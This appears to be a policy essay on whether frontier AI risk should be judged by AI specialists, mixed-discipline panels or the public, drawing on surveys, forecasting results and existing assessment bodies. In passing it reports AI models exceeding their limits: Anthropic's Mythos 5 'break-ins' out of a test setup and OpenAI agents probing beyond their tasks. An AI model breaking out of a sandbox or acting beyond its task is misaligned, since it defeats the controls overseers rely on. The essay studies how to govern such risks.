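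Experts would still have to judge the overall likelihood after such experiments, with no past cases to check their estimates against. They also could not say with much confidence whether a risk was below an acceptable limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the groups best placed to work on each unsolved problem, and almost every list includes the developers' own teams. Since no outside profession has taken on the subject, those teams may end up defining the danger, choosing the tests and judging the results.

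## Whether AI specialists should judge alone

Some people would let AI specialists alone judge frontier AI, preferably specialists who don't work for the company under review. Others want experts from several disciplines to share the judgement, and still others want the people who bear the risk to have a say.

### The case for specialists

Few people understand how these systems work. Anthropic first blamed its break-ins on faulty tests. It took the company's own researchers to overturn that explanation, by rerunning Mythos 5 with altered evidence. A lawyer or a virologist could hardly have designed that experiment, and might not have known it was possible. A panel of outsiders reviewing the case in August would probably have had to accept the first explanation.

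Broad panels are also slow. People from ten professions need time just to agree on what "control" means, while engineers can retrain an internal model every day.

Assessors can see unreleased models, security flaws and trade secrets, and they may leak them. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, and the chances are independent, a panel of 10 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak that year and a panel of 60 has about a 45% chance.

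These are good reasons not to make a large committee approve every change to a model, but they don't justify excluding other disciplines altogether. A mixed panel can decide in advance what a sandbox must withstand and whom the company must warn when the sandbox fails, then leave daily decisions to specialists. Most members would not need to see code. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the secrets, whatever their professions.

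Technical understanding also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Anthropic's specialists produced both the mistaken explanation and the better one, and the mistaken one suited the company.

### The case for several disciplines

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), a one-page editorial in *Science*, is an influential statement of this position. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office. They complained that companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach", which considers people and organisations as well as the technology, could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

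The editorial argues its case without data, and the word "only" makes its claim a strong one. Taking the tests offline would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins without any study of society. But the tests were online because two companies had misunderstood each other, and a purely technical review of the model would not have found that misunderstanding.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of accidents in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts things into categories.) They argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its staff and their incentives, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new plane, nobody told the pilots, and fatal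 crashes followed.

Another example is a model that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A health economist might well have spotted the problem, while more skill in machine learning probably would not have helped.

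Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters and looked for the habits that preceded them, such as constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". They had no sample of organisations to compare, so their study can't show how often the same habits do no harm.

They also reject the idea of risk "from AI", because they think risk arises from how the parts of a system interact. OpenAI's missing monitoring and misunderstood warnings fit their account of disasters well. But OpenAI also found that training had reinforced its agents' attempts to probe beyond their tasks, and finding and correcting that requires AI specialists.

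Some of this dispute is about what AI safety research covers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically reviewed the field in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023, then added papers traced from 11 influential ones. They screened 2,783 results and kept 383. Most of these dealt with practical engineering problems, and few with human extinction. The most common of eight kinds of risk was noisy or unusual data. The review concludes that the field should welcome people with many different motives and perspectives.

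The search terms may partly explain the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and researchers often call a model robust when it copes with noisy data. As they acknowledge, the review also missed much of the work that companies and online forums publish. It excluded papers about a single narrow application, the kind a doctor or a power engineer would be most likely to publish. The review therefore shows that AI safety covers many problems, but not how many disciplines work on them.

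In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research aimed at preventing harm from AI, from biased software to terrorism, and that researchers on both kinds of harm should take part in political discussions. The right mix of experts depends on the question. Including both would be sensible for a parliamentary committee, but a panel that checks whether a sandbox leaks doesn't need an expert on bias.

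### Do AI specialists ask other disciplines for help?

Nobody would need to require mixed panels if AI specialists regularly consulted other disciplines. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Among those surveyed, 32 worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones, 25 on governance and 10 on ethics and other normative questions. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance researchers.

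Participants also rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of people's skills. Sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers' preference for studies of people was 0.32 points smaller.

All the groups wanted to do more research with people than they were doing, and the barriers they rated highest were time and money. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers may therefore avoid studies with people partly because of the expense.

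Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and over 90% of the participants were in North America or Europe. People who attend such a conference are probably more open to other disciplines than most AI engineers are, so the real gap may be wider. The survey covered habits and preferences and did not test judgement.

Bringing the groups together has not been easy. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting of AI safety researchers and people who study the fairness and accountability of AI, which Lazar helped organise in November 2023. More than two years later, one of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed still thought the 2026 conference's attempts to connect the groups had been superficial.

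Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding human participants to a study just to make it look valid. An assessment panel could likewise appoint one sociologist to make its work look valid, then ignore her advice.

### The case for a public say

Adding experts from other fields, such as virology, doesn't make a panel of AI specialists democratic. People who want the public involved argue that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much danger others should accept.

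Experts also expect more good from AI than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which about 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The survey also found that 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. The experts may be right, but if they alone weighed AI's dangers against its benefits, they would assume larger benefits than most people expect.

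In March 2024, Taiwan's government asked the public what should be done about scammers who were using AI-generated videos of famous people to defraud its citizens. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, describes the process in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The government sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen numbers, and about 440 people then took part in a discussion. Tang considers it a success, though she helped run it.

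Most people have seen fraud on Facebook, but citizens could not discuss an unreleased model in the same way unless the company or a regulator told them about it. Advocacy groups could speak for some of those affected. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes that much work on AI safety leaves these groups out, and says their exact role remains an open question.

Asking the public to estimate rare risks works badly. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Citizens can more usefully say which harms matter most to them, or how long a delay they would accept for extra safety. The US committee on recombinant DNA went further by seating members of the public alongside scientists who could explain the experiments.

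### What the forecasting tournament found

All three positions include claims about who judges well. The best-known attempt to compare experts with other forecasters on catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI or nuclear war. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded.

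| Forecast for 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, so four months of contact between people with different backgrounds did not produce agreement.

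The format may be partly to blame. Participants later complained that they had mostly exchanged written comments with anonymous teammates and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing extinction. A panel that met in person and questioned witnesses might do better.

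By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and subject-matter experts had been about equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But neither group on its own beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, while the superforecasters had given 9.7%. This is some support for letting specialists lead. However, the experts were less accurate on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect fast progress in their own field,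 which makes their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast.

Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on the long-run risks, so a regulator can't find the right answer about extinction by asking whoever predicted the benchmarks best.

### Why pooling helps, and when it doesn't

The clearest gain came from combining forecasts. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts from people in the same profession can also help, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out, so this gain isn't necessarily evidence for mixed panels.

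The statistical case for a mixed group is that its members may share fewer mistakes. If everyone's typical error is the same size, the typical error of their average is:

error of the average = e × √(s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here e is one person's typical error, n is the number of people, and s is the correlation between their errors. If s is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

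| Group | One person's error | Correlation (s) | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 similar specialists | 10 points | 0.5 | 7.4 points |
| 100 similar specialists | 10 points | 0.5 | 7.1 points |
| 10 people from varied fields | 10 points | 0.2 | 5.3 points |
| 10 people from varied fields who know less about the question | 14 points | 0.2 | 7.4 points |

Adding 90 more specialists of the same kind hardly helps. Replacing some of them with people who make different mistakes helps more, but the advantage disappears if the newcomers' errors are 40% larger. Nobody has measured the size or overlap of these errors for panels on frontier AI. Averaging can't remove errors that everyone makes, and the tournament suggests that different groups share some errors, since experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.

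### Do experts still underestimate AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, though the set was small and GPT-5.2 had solved only five problems.

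The spring survey had similar results. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, and the public said 3. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Claude Mythos. The three groups' forecasts were nearly the same, so adding the public's view would have changed little.

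Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason is that some forecasters relied on their sense of how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend.

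An assessment body should put a simple trend line next to the experts' forecast and make the experts explain any difference. In these cases, that would have helped more than changing who was on the panel. It would not help with a danger that has no trend line, such as loss of control.

### Agreement across disciplines on what to do

People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how to reduce it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts to rate 27 safety measures. The 76 who replied worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

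They agreed to a surprising extent. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% thought that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and between 62% and 87% thought so of outside audits before release. The 27 measures in the survey also included registering large training runs and assessing risks before training, but neither was among the eight that ranked highest overall. The survey took place before the 2026 break-ins, which might have changed some answers.

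Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This removed most of the reasons to object. People working in industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied, so the survey may also have missed people who knew of practical problems. Agreement between disciplines makes a measure easier to adopt, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgment is correct.

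### Stanford's review of AI research

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has for years used a mixed panel to consider research's possible harm to society. University ethics boards normally consider harm to study participants, and most AI research has none. Researchers who apply for certain grants describe the dangers of their project and how they would reduce them. The panel then approves the statement or discusses it with them, and they receive the money only after completing the process. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* quotes a founder calling the review "more of a collaborative than a compliance model".

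The panel's chairs came from computer science, political science, biomedical ethics and philosophy, according to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*. Other members included a sociologist and a communication specialist.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, analysed the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit another.

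This is decent evidence that a mixed panel can review AI research early without turning researchers against it. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues recommend similar reviews for US government grants after five years of running the Stanford process. They have an obvious interest in the process, but it has at least lasted.

The study can't show that the panel's judgements were good. It relied on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding, and nobody measured whether the revised projects did less harm. It also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that a panel of computer scientists would have changed just as many projects. A Stanford grant also involves much less money and secrecy than a frontier training run.

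A better test would give the same evidence to several panels, some with only AI specialists and others mixed. Each panel could review the records of a real incident, stopping before the cause became clear, and then say what had gone wrong and what might happen next. Researchers could compare the panels' answers with what investigators later found. Members should write down their views before they meet, because psychologists have often found that groups discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has, so a mixed panel might never hear what only its virologist had noticed.

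### Who sits on the existing bodies

Governments have already set up several bodies to assess AI, with quite different members.

| Body | Who does the work | Who chooses them | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 people from many countries and several disciplines, serving in a personal capacity | The UN General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | Mainly published evidence; it cannot demand access to a model |
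| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Bengio leads the writers; more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel | Mainly published evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff, most of them technical, including specialists in security, biology and social effects | The institute | Models, some of them unreleased, by agreement with developers |
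| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small, mostly technical staff, with help from other agencies | The Commerce Department | Models, by agreement with developers |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts in AI | The European Commission | It can warn the EU's AI Office about a model, and the office can demand information |

The groups with the broadest membership have the least access to AI developers' unreleased work. The UN panel includes the journalist Maria Ressa as well as computer scientists, but it can't test unreleased models. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against the panel's appointment. Nelson and the economist Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the report has drawn on critics of a purely technical approach. But it mostly relies on what companies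 and researchers publish.

CAISI and the UK institute, the agencies that test models, have more technical staff, but both accept in principle that technical skill isn't enough. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) points out that CAISI's parent agency has called AI systems "inherently socio-technical", and that the UK institute promised "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks in its founding document. The UK institute has gone further in practice by studying persuasion and other social effects as well as weapons and hacking. CAISI concentrates on dangers to national security. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with defence, energy and health agencies, which gave it access to other specialists without hiring them.

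The EU requires its panel members to be experts in AI and independent of AI developers. The expertise rule may exclude a virologist who knows little about AI, even if she would be the best judge of a biological risk. Industry, civil society and others have a separate forum, which keeps lobbyists away from the technical work. But people who raise a new kind of danger in the forum have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to look into it.

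### Finding people who are independent

Many of the best-qualified AI specialists work for the companies that need assessing. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 70% of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went into industry and 20% into universities. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. One interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study worried that people trust the companies' evidence because they assume the best scientists work there, even though the companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust.

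A ban on assessors who have worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know where problems are likely to be. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he led research at the UK institute. But a former employee may still own shares that rise in value if the next model goes ahead, or may hope to return. People also move from policy work to developers. One writer of the Carnegie guide to SB 53, for example, joined Anthropic.

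An agency can reduce these conflicts by making staff sell their shares, keeping them away from their former employer's models, and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed. But each rule makes the job less attractive, and agencies already struggle to compete for staff. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, and leading developers can offer experienced researchers several times that. The UK gave its AI taskforce £100 million in 2023, and the institute that grew out of it has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. That salary is high for the British civil service but well below what the companies pay.

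People often join a government agency because they want to do useful work, so CAISI's stop-work order and the removal of its new head within days probably discouraged applicants as much as the salary did. Embedded evaluators would have to come from the same small pool, and about five frontier companies would also be trying to hire from it.

Most virologists, accident investigators and organisational researchers do not work for AI companies, so an agency setting up a mixed panel can find independent ones more easily and usually pay them less. It still needs AI specialists to run tests and recognise misleading answers. Some of the developers' money also reaches other disciplines, as an industry group helped to pay for the laboratory trial of novices. The agency should therefore check the ties to developers of every panel member, not only the AI specialists.
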